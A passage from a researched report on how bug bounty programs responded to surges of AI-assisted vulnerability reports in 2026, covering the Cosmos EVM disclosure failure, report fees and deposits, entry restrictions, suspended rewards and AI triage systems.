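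The timeline supports KiiChain. Cosmos Labs sent its first private email 40 hours before the theft from TAC, but recommended an upgrade rather than a halt. When the company did recommend halting, XRPL EVM stopped within about 30 minutes of asking its validators, in the middle of a Sunday night, and was back after 14 hours and 17 minutes. If the first email had told chains to halt, and TAC and KiiChain had acted as quickly, the thieves would have made about $2.5 million (45%) less. That advice would have come too late for MANTRA, which needed a private warning in the week after 13 August.

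Chains that Cosmos Labs didn't know about had even less warning. Public advice to halt came on 25 August, according to Rekt, and The Defiant's *Cosmos Labs Urges EVM Chains To Halt* also dates it to six days after the patch.

In its post-mortem, Cosmos Labs admitted that it had assessed the flaw wrongly and explained the decisions that followed. It defended the silent process by noting that it had patched 37 flaws this way in 13 months without an outside developer publishing an attack path. That record is less reassuring because the 37 flaws weren't comparable to this one. The company reserved the silent process for flaws that didn't threaten funds on live chains, so most of them would have been of little use to a thief.

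The company also said it had coordinated with 40 chains and helped 13 others patch or halt before anyone attacked them. Carrera called the company's handling "outstanding", praising its clear advisories and its availability throughout the weekend. This need not contradict KiiChain's complaint, because Carrera's team was already in touch with Cosmos Labs and had established on 21 August that its own chain lacked the features the attack required, so it could wait for instructions.

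In a dispute that remains unresolved, KiiChain says the attack relied on three defects and that Cosmos Labs has publicly fixed only one. MANTRA found that the released fix blocked a working copy of the attack, but this doesn't rule out other defects, because removing one necessary step is enough to stop an attack. The Hacker News found two further balance fixes in the public code that the official advisory doesn't mention, and recommended that chains install both.

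### Was the flood to blame?

According to The Block and The Hacker News, Cosmos Labs' post-mortem attributes the thefts to the failed reproduction, the choice of patch process and the Push Chain post. Neither article mentions report volume or a shortage of staff. Cosmos Labs could conveniently have blamed an overwhelmed team, especially after the figures Plunkett made public in April, so the omission is slight evidence against the idea that the flood caused the error.

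The handling of the report is better evidence. An engineer proposed a fix 18 days after the report arrived, so it wasn't lost in a queue. On 20 May, the team merged a related balance fix and copied it into both release lines within a day. It took about 90 days to do the same for the April flaw. The team could clearly move a fix quickly that month, so it most likely delayed this one because it thought the flaw wasn't urgent. A backlog of unread reports also can't explain the decision to stay with the silent process in August, because everyone involved knew by then that live funds were at risk.

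A weaker version of the theory is harder to dismiss. Testing an attack on several configurations takes time, and someone with dozens of other reports to judge may stop sooner. That could raise the risk in the example above from one in six to one in three. But the timing alone doesn't show that this happened, because every report to the program that spring arrived during the flood, including the ones it handled well. A record of how long the testers spent on this claim would be much better evidence.

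Having more people look for flaws also helped Cosmos Labs discover its mistake. At least two outside parties found the same flaw after the April report, judging by the early August reports and Hacken's audit. None of the accounts credits AI with these discoveries, but they suggest that the company couldn't count on being the only one who knew about it.

### What private patching would have changed

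Cosmos Labs has since adopted a monthly private process. Under that process, a fix merged on 15 May would have reached chain teams that week and the public on 1 June. The teams could have tried the attack on their own settings, and one might well have noticed that 18-decimal chains were vulnerable.

The severity rating still affects how chain teams learn about a patch. Cosmos Labs emails them only about critical patches and expects them to find the rest by watching for new version labels in the private repositories. Under the April rating, it probably wouldn't have emailed them about this flaw. Teams that weren't watching would have had no warning until 1 June, when Cosmos Labs published the full details for anyone to read, including attackers. The same is true of chains without access to the repositories, including any the company didn't know about.

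The new rules are a large improvement for flaws that Cosmos Labs correctly rates as critical. It stops adding critical fixes three days before the monthly week-long freeze, so teams get at least ten days between private and public release, compared with the 20 hours MANTRA had. However, before publication, chain teams are allowed to give validators only a finished program, not the source code. Validators therefore have to install software they can't inspect or wait until the source code is public.

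Halting a chain has also become an option before any theft occurs. CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) reports that validators stopped the Cosmos Hub around 1 December to patch a flaw that nobody had exploited.

### The macOS flaw

In August, The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* covered a real flaw in Apple's software, but much of the headline was wrong. The article, which followed a report in the Financial Times, blamed a bounty inbox full of "AI slop", so this seemed to be a clearer case of a flaw buried under AI reports.

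Bynario, a seven-person security startup in Milan, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible macOS flaws in three weeks. One was in Screen Sharing, which lets someone control a Mac from another computer. According to TechSpot, a person who had logged in through an older password system could read protected files and then run commands with full control of the machine. The flaw exposed only Macs with the older system switched on.

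Apple had begun limiting how many reports each researcher could have open because its engineers were receiving so many poor ones. According to Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, Apple's system refused the report because Bynario had reached its limit, so it never reached the engineers. Bynario was itself a heavy user of AI, and its own earlier submissions had filled its allowance.

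Apple did learn of the flaw. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* reports that Apple later contacted the researchers and investigated. According to TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported*, Apple released the fix on 27 July, a week before Leong's article. According to the timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*, Bynario's chief executive, Alfredo Pesoli, "and others" had reported the flaw before that date. Apple might therefore have learned of it even if Bynario had given up.

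The $200,000 figure comes from Pesoli, who estimated that the flaw would sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple did not offer that amount as a reward, and Pesoli stood to benefit if the finding sounded valuable.

Apple's patch is good evidence that the flaw existed. The evidence that the limit caused a delay is weaker, because it comes mainly from Bynario, and later articles largely repeat the same newspaper story. The claim is still plausible. If it is true, poor reports can obstruct good ones even when reviewers make no mistakes, by leading a company to restrict what it accepts. It is unclear how long the delay lasted.

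### Misses that stay hidden

These cases became public because Park published the CometBFT flaw, Bynario spoke to a newspaper and thieves emptied accounts. A researcher whose valid report is rejected may give up, and nobody outside the program hears of the report. Counting known cases will therefore understate the problem by an unknown amount.

When valid reports increase, a program can miss more real flaws even if its reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose it wrongly rejects or underrates 5% of valid reports. With nine valid reports a month, it makes about one such mistake every two months. With 90, it makes four or five a month, or nine if haste doubles the error rate. If better AI-assisted reports raised the number of valid submissions, the program would therefore mishandle more real flaws unless triage also improved, although it would fix many more too.

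A program could estimate its error rate by having a second engineer recheck a random sample of rejected reports. At half an hour each, 100 reports would take 50 hours. Even if none of them were real, the share of real flaws among all rejected reports could still plausibly be as high as 3%. For a program that rejects 1,000 reports a month, that would mean 30 real flaws missed each month.

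## Does charging for each report keep weak ones out?

Two crypto programs now charge for each report, so that senders bear some of the burden of being wrong. The Ethereum Foundation requires a small payment in ether, and since October 2026 Firedancer has required one SOL, the Solana blockchain's token. A fee should stop people from sending reports they expect to fail, but neither program has published figures showing whether it does, so the case for fees is still mostly theoretical.

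### The sender's decision

For someone who only wants the money, a report is worth sending when

p × R > c + f

where p is the chance that the program pays, R is the reward, c is the cost of writing the report and f is the fee. Take a $10,000 reward and an AI-assisted report that costs $5 to produce. Without a fee, the sender breaks even at a chance of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. One SOL was worth about $73 in late November 2026. Adding it raises the total cost to $78 and the break-even chance to about 0.8%, or one in 128.

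If each review takes half an hour, a program that received only break-even reports would spend 1,000 hours on reviews for each report it paid for without the fee in place. With the fee, it would spend 64 hours. Most reports are better than break-even, so real programs should spend less time per paid report than this in both cases.

The fee matters much less to someone who works by hand. If finding the flaw takes $2,000 worth of their time, the search is worth starting only if they have at least a 20% chance of getting the $10,000. The fee raises that minimum to 20.7%.

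The size of the reward matters too:

| Reward | Break-even chance, no fee | Break-even chance, $73 fee |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1% | 15.6% |
| $2,000 | 0.25% | 3.9% |
| $10,000 | 0.05% | 0.78% |
| $100,000 | 0.005% | 0.078% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0078% |

A flat fee is least effective against claims of critical flaws, which pay the most and which AI tools are prone to make about harmless bugs. It mainly discourages small claims, including honest ones. For example, a careful researcher with a 10% chance at the $500 Cosmos Labs pays for a low-severity flaw can expect $50 on average. That covers the $5 of writing but not the $78, so a researcher who cares about the money won't send the report.

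A program could charge more for claims of higher severity, which would also discourage exaggeration. But the fee for a $100,000 claim would have to be about $730 to give it the same break-even chance as a $10,000 claim, and some people who find critical flaws don't have $730 to risk.

The formula also depends on how likely senders think they are to be paid. Someone who trusts a chatbot's "critical" finding may put the chance at 50% and willingly pay the fee. The fee screens for confidence, so it can let through wrong reports from people who believe them. It may still teach those people something, since ten rejected reports would cost them $730, whereas ten rejections from a free program would take only the time spent writing.

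The best argument for a fee is that it gives people a reason to check their findings first. Suppose an AI tool produces 100 findings, two of which are real flaws worth $10,000 each. For $10 per finding, the user can run a test that removes 90 of the 98 false ones and keeps both real ones. The user's profit would be:

| | Send all 100 | Check first and send 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | $19,500 | $18,950 |
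| $73 fee | $12,200 | $18,220 |

Checking reports before sending them wastes $550 of the user's money without the fee, but adds about $6,000 to their profit with it. The program then gets ten reports instead of 100 and still learns of both flaws. But sending everything unchecked would still be profitable, so the fee works only on people who can check their reports and who bother to calculate that checking earns them more.

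### How the Ethereum Foundation charges

An earlier Google form, the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Bug Bounty Submission*, asked for a description of the attack, its impact and the affected code, and charged nothing. The Ethereum Foundation has since moved to a form with a payment step:

1. The researcher prepares a working proof of concept, preferably in Kurtosis, a tool that sets up a private test network.
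2. The form gives the details of a payment in ether. The researcher pays from a connected wallet, or uses another wallet and pastes the transaction's identifier into the form. A countdown shows how long the payment request remains valid.
3. The payment unlocks submission, and the form confirms that the foundation has received the report.
4. The foundation reviews the report. If it is out of scope or has no proof of concept, the foundation doesn't reply.

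In its guidance for AI agents, the Ethereum Foundation describes the payment as a "small ETH burn (anti-spam)", without giving an amount or the date the charge began. A burn permanently destroys the ether, and the foundation gives no refunds. The main rules page, *Program Bug Bounty*, doesn't mention the burn, so some researchers may discover it only when they're ready to submit.

### How Firedancer charges

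Jump Crypto, which develops Firedancer, introduced its burn after a difficult contest. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reports in *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費* that 162 researchers competing for $1 million sent 809 reports between 9 April and 9 May. They identified 127 separate security issues, and almost half of the valid reports were duplicates. This implies roughly 250 valid reports, so about 560 (70%) were bogus or otherwise ineligible.

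At the worst point, 299 reports were waiting for review, or about 150 hours of work at half an hour each. Jump Crypto said invalid reports had taken up so much of its engineers' time that they were late fixing important bugs. Ishan Bhatt, a researcher there, said that judging bugs still takes a lot of work, even though AI has made them easy to find.

The contest already required a proof of concept. Immunefi, which hosted it, listed acceptable examples, such as a sequence of network packets that crashes the validator. This requirement evidently didn't keep the number of bad reports manageable.

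Researchers now have to burn one SOL when they submit a report, and they lose it even if the report is a duplicate. 吳 put the cost at about $100 in late October. By late November one SOL was worth about $73, so the fee had fallen by more than a quarter without any decision by Jump Crypto. The new submission system also limits reports to 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 English words, which makes bad reports quicker to read but no less profitable.

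Jump Crypto raised its rewards at the same time. It offered double the standard reward for valid findings until 20 November, and triple, up to $300,000, for flaws in Alpenglow, Solana's new voting system. The higher rewards helped offset the fee for honest researchers, but they also weakened the deterrent. At October's price, a claim for the full $300,000 was worth sending if it had a 0.035% chance of being paid, which is lower than the break-even chance for a $10,000 reward with no fee.

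### Fees, burns and deposits

A program that keeps its fees makes money from every report it rejects. If Firedancer had charged $100 per report in the spring contest and kept the money, it would have collected almost $81,000. Researchers who already suspect programs of rejecting good reports would have had another reason for suspicion. Burning removes it, because nobody receives the money. (Destroying one SOL makes every other SOL very slightly scarcer, but the effect on a large holder's wealth is negligible.)

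Burning the fee doesn't remove the larger conflict of interest, because a program still saves $10,000 when it wrongly rejects a valid $10,000 report. The burn proves that the program isn't running its bounty to collect fees, but not that it judges reports fairly.

In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen proposes a gentler version, in which a researcher puts down about $100 and gets it back if the report is "at all earnest", even if it's mistaken. Cohen created the file-sharing system BitTorrent and founded the blockchain company Chia Network, whose engineers, he says, have spent a lot of time on AI slop.

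| | Plain fee | Burn | Cohen's deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Sender loses the money | Sender loses the money | Sender gets it back |
| Careless report | Sender loses the money | Sender loses the money | Sender loses the money |
| Who gains when the sender loses | The program or platform | Nobody | The program, unless it gives the money away |
| Extra decision for reviewers | None | None | Was the sender earnest? |

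With a deposit, the expected cost of a report depends on how likely the sender is to lose the deposit. If the careful researcher with a 10% chance at $500 has a 5% chance of losing a $100 deposit, the expected cost is $10, including $5 for writing. That is well below the report's average payout of $50. A careless sender who loses the deposit nine times out of ten faces an expected cost of $95, also including writing. The deposit separates these two people much better than a burn does, provided that reviewers can tell them apart.

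That is hard when a chatbot can write in an earnest tone. It also gives researchers something new to argue about. Under Cohen's rules, Doyeon Park would probably have lost the deposit on the report that Cosmos marked as spam, which would have been a second grievance. Cohen expects such arguments and says programs may have to charge a fee instead if there are too many.

Cohen also points out that fees and deposits could attract scammers, who could set up bounties for fake projects full of security holes, keep the money and refuse to pay anyone. A burn prevents this because the scammer would get nothing. One reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would work if researchers could verify the donation.

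The same reader suggested a rule used by Sherlock, a company that runs audit contests. Sherlock pays researchers only if they have at least two valid findings and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. Nobody pays up front, and the rule is far stricter than a $73 fee. The user with 100 findings and two real flaws would earn nothing by sending them all. Even if checking cut the list to ten, two valid reports would be exactly 20%, so the user would have to remove one more invalid report. The rule suits contests better than standing bounties because a newcomer to a bounty program may only find one flaw.

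### Newcomers and duplicates

Someone who earns $10 a day would have to work for more than a week to pay a $73 fee. Even a researcher with good odds may be unable to afford a run of bad luck. If each report has a 10% chance of payment, a researcher who submits ten has about a 35% chance of being paid for none of them and losing $730 in fees.

Charging for each report would hurt newcomers most because they're wrong more often. At the 15% validity rate that Intigriti gives for new researchers, a report with a $500 reward is worth $75 on average, just less than the $78 it would cost to send.

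The objection is weaker for programs that pay more. Firedancer's 2025 reward scale on Immunefi started at $5,000 for a low-severity flaw. A newcomer with a 15% chance at that sum would earn $750 on average, so the fee would be worth paying if they could afford it. A program could help those who can't by waiving the fee for a researcher's first report, but it would need identity checks to stop people from opening new accounts to get more free reports.

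The charge for duplicates is harder to defend because it penalizes people whose work was sound. If the one-SOL burn had applied to Firedancer's spring contest, researchers who had found real flaws would have lost about $12,000 on duplicates. When half of valid reports are duplicates, a researcher who is 90% sure of a finding has a 45% chance of being paid.

Programs have some reasons to charge for duplicates anyway. A duplicate still takes time to review, and if duplicates were free, people could send the most obvious findings without risk. But duplicates can be valuable, as the August reports of the Cosmos EVM flaw were. A fee would have given those researchers a reason not to report the flaw, especially if they suspected others had found it.

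A program that burns its fees could still reimburse people for valid duplicates out of its own budget. At the scale of the Firedancer contest, this would cost about $12,000, little compared with a $1 million prize pool. Researchers would then have to trust the program to say which reports were valid. Before the burn, Firedancer's rules on Immunefi required the program to give clear and verifiable evidence that someone else had already reported a flaw, or else treat the report as valid. This protection against false claims of duplication is worth more now that a researcher whose report is ruled a duplicate loses the fee as well as the reward.

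### Finders who don't pay

A fee could also lead someone to publish or sell a real flaw instead of reporting it, but a one-SOL fee ($73) is unlikely to decide the matter for a serious flaw. In October, the team behind the XRP Ledger, a blockchain, faced criticism over a $250,000 payment to a hacker who had reported a flaw. *XRPL branded 'cheap' for paying infinite XRP exploiter just $250K* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the crypto investigator ZachXBT called the payment cheap and warned that it invited $100 million in future losses. A one-SOL fee would have reduced that payment by 0.03%. Anyone tempted to sell such a flaw cares about the size of the reward and whether the program will pay it.

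Fees are a bigger worry for borderline findings, such as Park's first report, because the expected reward is close to zero. A researcher who has to pay to submit one may just post the bug publicly. The Ethereum Foundation doesn't reward flaws that have been published, but that rule won't deter a researcher who doesn't expect a reward.

The obvious remedy is to let people who don't want a reward report for free. If R is zero, a report can't make money however little effort it takes, so a free inbox should attract few people who are guessing for profit. (curl went further and ended rewards for everyone.) The program would have to refuse later requests for payment, or people would test their guesses in the free inbox and claim rewards for the correct ones.

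Neither program clearly lets people report for free if they forgo a reward. The Ethereum Foundation's rules require all reports to go through its form, which requires the burn. This includes reports from anonymous researchers, who can't collect a reward. 吳 describes Firedancer's fee as covering all reports and mentions no exception. It seems a mistake to charge people who offer to report flaws in such important infrastructure for free.

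### Have the fees worked?

The limited evidence from Ethereum isn't encouraging. The form that requires the burn also includes a warning about slow replies "due to a large increase in reports", which should no longer be necessary if the fee had solved the problem. But the foundation may have written the warning before the burn had any effect, or may not have updated it since.

Firedancer's fee is only weeks old, and its effect will be hard to isolate because Jump Crypto introduced it together with higher rewards and a length limit, and Firedancer also screens reports with AI. The spring contest is also a poor baseline, because a month-long competition for $1 million attracts far more reports than a standing bounty. If the contest paid out the full amount, it paid an average of more than $1,200 per report, including the useless ones, so a $100 fee wouldn't have deterred the average contestant.

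A higher share of valid reports wouldn't by itself show that a fee works. Suppose reports fall from 100 a month to 40, and valid ones from ten to eight. The valid share doubles from 10% to 20%, and at half an hour per report, the engineers save 30 hours a month. But two real flaws a month also go unreported. Whether that's a good trade depends on how serious those flaws are, and on whether the engineers would have had time to recognize them among the other 98 reports.

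## What happens when programs restrict entry or stop paying?

Two crypto projects, Decred and Zcash, closed their bounty programs in spring 2026 because they received too many poor reports. Decred reopened its program two months later. Outside crypto, Nextcloud, Google and GitHub restricted entry or rewards during the year. Few of these programs have published results. HackerOne has published some, and its report volume was still at record levels in the quarter when it began checking researchers' identities.

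Each kind of barrier also keeps out some honest people:

| Barrier | What the researcher faces | Whom it can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory proof of concept | No reward without a working attack | People who understand a flaw but can't build the attack |
| Reputation threshold | Few or no reports until earlier ones have proved valid | Newcomers, including experts who are new to the platform |
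| Identity check | An official document and often a selfie | Minors, people without accepted documents, people who need anonymity |
| Limit on reports | A cap on how many reports one person can send or have open | Productive researchers as well as spammers |
| Invitation-only tier | Better pay and faster replies for proven researchers | Anyone without a record in that program |
| Suspended rewards | Public credit but no money | People who make a living from bounties |

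### Demanding more proof

Programs often start by demanding more proof, since most people with a real flaw can supply it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did this in March. Its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires a simple, reproducible test case for any reward. Mozilla still accepts reports without credible evidence but gives them much lower priority. It also gives its own automated tools seven days to find a flaw first, because some researchers had been racing to report flaws before the tools found them. That rule is meant to reduce duplicate reports, which requiring proof does not prevent.

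Three other programs demanded proof and later had to restrict submissions or stop paying. In March, Google asked for stronger evidence, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes this request but presents it as a ban on AI-generated reports. Six months after the request, Google stopped accepting most of these reports. GitHub, the code-hosting site, began requiring a working proof of concept in May, according to daily.dev, and restricted entry in July. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, was demanding screenshots by 13 April and ended its rewards eight days later.

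The demands may have stopped some bad reports, but evidently not enough. Screenshots are weak evidence, and someone still has to run each attack and judge whether it's realistic. Sophos describes a submission so vivid that its engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce it before they found that it was entirely fabricated.

Sophos also points out a risk in asking researchers to prove the full harm a flaw could cause. Programs have traditionally told researchers to stop at the first sign of a flaw, so that they don't end up in customers' data, and proving the full harm requires going further. This is less of a problem for a blockchain protocol, because the researcher can attack a private copy of it.

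### Track records and invitations

Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers, received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its security team could handle. Cosmos Labs gets that many in a day or two. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) sets a minimum Signal of 1.0 for submitting reports. Signal is a score HackerOne gives researchers based on the quality of their past reports. Newcomers could at first still send a limited number of reports, but since 19 February they have had to message the security team on Slack, a chat service, instead.

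GitHub combined a reputation threshold with an invitation-only tier for reports made from 27 July. The tier itself wasn't new, since GitHub (2023) had already published criteria for joining its VIP program. The changes announced by GitHub (2026) made the tier permanent and set separate pay scales:

| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify for VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | One |
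| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | Two |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |

GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every level, and a critical flaw had previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The pay cut alone is a poor filter. If an AI-assisted report costs $5 to produce, halving a $20,000 reward raises the chance of payment needed to break even from 0.025% to 0.05%, which will hardly deter anyone. A researcher who puts in $2,000 worth of work would need a 20% chance instead of 10%.

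The threshold probably does more. Researchers who haven't reached it get up to four initial submissions, so nobody can send 100 guesses from one new account. GitHub says this "isn't a wall against new researchers" and that four reports are enough to demonstrate skill. That may be optimistic, because if 15% of newcomers' reports are valid, as Intigriti says, and each report's chances are independent, 52% of newcomers would use up all four submissions without a valid report.

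Shutting newcomers out completely would save a lot of review work, but the program would also lose many valid reports. Suppose a program receives 1,000 reports, half of them from newcomers, and that 15% of newcomers' reports and 40% of everyone else's are valid. Excluding newcomers would halve the number of reports to review but lose 75 of the 275 valid ones, or 27%. The loss would be smaller if established researchers found the same flaws, and largest for unusual flaws that only an outsider would think to look for.

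A good record also doesn't guarantee a good report. According to Computing, Sophos' security chief, Ross McKerchar, told the Financial Times that bad reports come from amateurs and developers of fully automated systems, but also from seasoned researchers who are "sometimes getting led on by the agents". Those researchers would pass a reputation test and get the priority that Cosmos Labs gives to people it trusts.

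### Identity checks and report limits

A ban has little effect if the banned person can open another account. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne began requiring researchers to prove their identity before submitting to any program that pays. According to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, an outside company, Veriff, collects a physical document such as a passport and may ask for a live selfie. Researchers must be at least 18 and renew the check every year, and using a VPN, which hides a user's location, can lead to rejection. Bugcrowd has a similar check, which its *Verifying Your Identity* attributes to the number of poor reports from "newly created or rotating accounts".

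HackerOne and many crypto programs already checked identities before paying, but researchers now have to identify themselves before anyone knows whether their report is right. This is a drawback in crypto, where many people work under pseudonyms. HackerOne says the check should reduce poor submissions and speed up valid ones, and that programs without rewards remain open to anyone.

Identity checks may also help against criminals who use bounty programs. In 2022, Sophos paid $20,000 to a pseudonymous researcher for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but the device's internet address was in China. Sophos couldn't link the researcher to the attacks, but a document check would at least have made the false location harder to maintain.

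The identity checks haven't stopped the growth in reports at HackerOne, though it might have been faster without them. October's volume was just below September's record. Lee says the ratio of good reports to bad is improving but gives no figure. HackerOne was also hiring staff and closing some reports automatically, so it's impossible to isolate the effect of the checks.

In October, HackerOne gave its customers more control over who can submit to public programs and how many reports those programs receive. Lee doesn't explain how the volume controls work or how many customers use them. Bugcrowd has also introduced rate controls and permanently bans accounts for mass-producing submissions. A simple cap counts good and bad reports alike, so it can block valid ones. Apple's limit, for example, kept out Bynario's report of a real macOS flaw.

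### Ending or suspending rewards

Nextcloud had offered rewards of up to $10,000. On 21 April it announced that it had "discontinued" them, and the next day it changed the wording to "temporarily suspended". In its policy, Nextcloud blames a "massive increase of low quality reports" and says it hopes to resume payments once it finds a reliable filter. It still fixes valid flaws and credits the people who report them. According to Techzine, Nextcloud handled reports sent before 22 April under the old terms.

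Nextcloud lets researchers use AI but asks them to run it on their own hardware, so that details of a flaw don't leak. Researchers who follow this rule can't use the strongest models, which are available only through their makers' servers, so they have to use models that are more likely to be wrong.

HackerOne also suspended one program that spring, the Internet Bug Bounty, on 27 March. The program used money from software companies to reward people who found flaws in open-source projects, and had paid out more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Some coverage wrongly suggested that the whole platform had closed. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), for example, says that HackerOne is "pausing submissions".

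Bogus reports were probably not the main reason. The program paid only after a project's maintainers had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published an advisory crediting the finder, so very few bogus reports would have been paid. HackerOne (2026) says the reason was that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The finder received four fifths of each reward, and the project that had to fix the flaw received only one fifth.

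The fund may also have been short of money, since a surge in real flaws means more claims on it. When The Register (2026) asked whether AI-generated reports had contributed to the pause and to lower rewards, a spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said reward levels adjust to sponsors' contributions. Node.js had relied on the fund since 2016, so the pause stopped its rewards. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* stresses that this wasn't the project's decision.

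Google gave the opposite reason for its pause, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, which include the programming language Go. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, writes that Google may still accept reports of some of these flaws through its Cloud program.

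Google has suspended only part of its open-source bug bounty, so headlines about the suspension exaggerate the change. It still accepts supply-chain reports, which concern ways to slip malicious code into the software it distributes (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). These reports already paid better than others. An earlier version of the rules, in Google's *OSS VRP*, offered up to $31,337 for a supply-chain compromise in a flagship project and up to $7,500 for a product flaw. Google also encourages researchers to apply to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

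None of these three programs has shown what happened to its reports after it stopped paying, so curl's experience remains the best evidence on the effect of ending rewards.

### The crypto closures

Decred is a cryptocurrency whose holders vote on changes to its rules. Its bounty program had the same tenfold yearly increase in reports as Cosmos Labs'. On 13 April, Decred's *Program Delays* (2026) attributed its increase to AI. The backlog was seven to ten days, but the developers still thought the valid reports were worth the trouble. Five weeks later, Decred's *Bounty Program Hiatus* (2026) reported that submissions were getting longer and worse, and announced that the program would stay closed until the developers had some protection against spam.

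The protection was a $5 deposit in Decred's own currency. Decred's *Bounty Program Resumes* (2026) says that the deposit will be refunded for valid reports and may be refunded for honest mistakes. Cohen proposed the same kind of deposit, but twenty times larger. With a top reward of $30,000, an extra $5 barely changes the odds of success a guesser needs to break even, although having to buy the currency first may put some people off.

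Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide payment details. ZCG, the grants committee that ran its bug bounty program, closed the program after only a short time. The committee said duplicates and speculative reports were taking engineers away from fixes and audits, and that it could no longer fund a "disclosure lottery". Researchers can still report flaws privately, but without payment. ZCG continues to fund professional audits, including work that uses AI.

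ZCG expects the same result as curl, which received better reports after it stopped paying for them. But a flaw in a cryptocurrency can be worth far more to a thief than one in curl, so the comparison isn't very reassuring. One forum member warned that unrewarded researchers would have more reason to exploit flaws, and suggested moving the program to a platform such as Immunefi instead.

Other complaints had little to do with AI. A researcher called ouicate said that four of their findings were accepted, but that one was downgraded under criteria the maintainers introduced afterwards. The program's website had promised that no single organization would control severity ratings. One maintainer replied that the promised review panel didn't exist, as far as they knew, and that nobody had consulted the maintainers before announcing the program. When ouicate asked who would decide on payment,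 a committee member accused ouicate of being an AI bot and left the discussion. In *ZCG Security & Vulnerability Disclosure Initiative*, another researcher objected that critical flaws reported before the program began had earned nothing.

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 of a crypto program going invitation-only or permanently cutting its rewards. Firedancer raised them.

### Attackers don't wait for a program to reopen

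Four weeks after Decred reopened, a researcher used the program to report a flaw that had been in the code since 2016. It let someone spend the same coins twice and so create new ones. The reported version required a miner's help, so the developers judged it difficult to exploit and planned to release a fix the following week. Decred (2026) gives the timeline:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 03:12 | A researcher reports the flaw |
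| 14 August, 23:38 | Someone exploits it on Decred's test network |
| 16 August, 12:20 | Attacks on the live network begin, using a simpler method that needs no miner's help |
| 17 August, 19:24 | Decred notices the double spending |
| 18 August, 15:25 | Decred releases the fix |

The attacks created about 2,078 coins. Decred doesn't say who was responsible. Two people would be unlikely to discover a ten-year-old flaw independently within four days, though less so if both used similar AI tools. Alternatively, the attacker may have learned of the flaw from the reporter, in which case a closed program might have delayed the attack.

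The report still helped Decred. Its lead developer had nearly finished a fix before the attacks began, and the team released it 20 hours after noticing the attacks. If the program had still been closed, the developers might have had to find the cause and write the fix while the attacks continued.

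## Can AI sort the reports?

AI can already do much of the triage cheaply. The software company Elastic pays about $2 for an analysis that would take an engineer 30 to 60 minutes. It's much less clear how many real flaws these systems discard, because none of the companies that run them publishes a figure.

Better sorting leaves the program open to everyone, unlike a fee or an entry limit. In *Needle problem?*, Bugcrowd founder Ellis (2026) calls restrictions on who can submit a "bandaid at best" and argues that triage is the real bottleneck. According to a talk Ellis cites, Microsoft now gets around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but checking them still takes about 2,400 hours a month.

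### From submission to verdict

HackenProof has published the instructions its AI follows. According to *HackenProof Triage Skill*, the AI checks the code version, then the program's scope, then duplicates, and finally whether the claim is valid. This order saves money because the early checks are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary.

The AI looks for duplicates by searching earlier reports. The agent described in HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* compares the type of weakness, the method of attack, and the input that triggers the flaw. But a search can't match a flaw that nobody wrote down. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that a model that has learned from a project's old code changes may "discover" a flaw that the developers silently fixed years ago. Running the attack on the current release would show that the flaw is gone.

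Next, the AI compares the claim with the code. It finds the functions the report names, traces whether an attacker's input can reach them, and looks for checks that would stop the attack. It can make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the report, and it can also reject a real flaw because it wrongly concludes that some check prevents it.

If the claim passes the earlier checks, the system builds a temporary copy of the software with no internet access and runs the researcher's steps on it. But a failed attempt to reproduce the bug can be misleading, as it was in the Cosmos EVM case.

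The system then closes the report, asks the researcher for more information, or passes it to a person. In some systems the AI only recommends one of these actions, while in others it closes reports that no person has read.

### Elastic's system

In August 2026, Elastic published the most detailed account of an AI triage system so far. Elastic's HackerOne program used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, but received over 1,390 in the first half of 2026. Reviewing these at 30 to 60 minutes each would take 700 to 1,400 hours, roughly full-time work for one engineer.

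HackerOne's own AI filters the reports first, and Elastic's system sees only those that pass. Anthropic's model Claude then works through eight stages:

1. Summarize what the researcher claims.
2. Decide whether it is a security problem or normal behaviour.
3. Judge whether a realistic attacker could exploit it.
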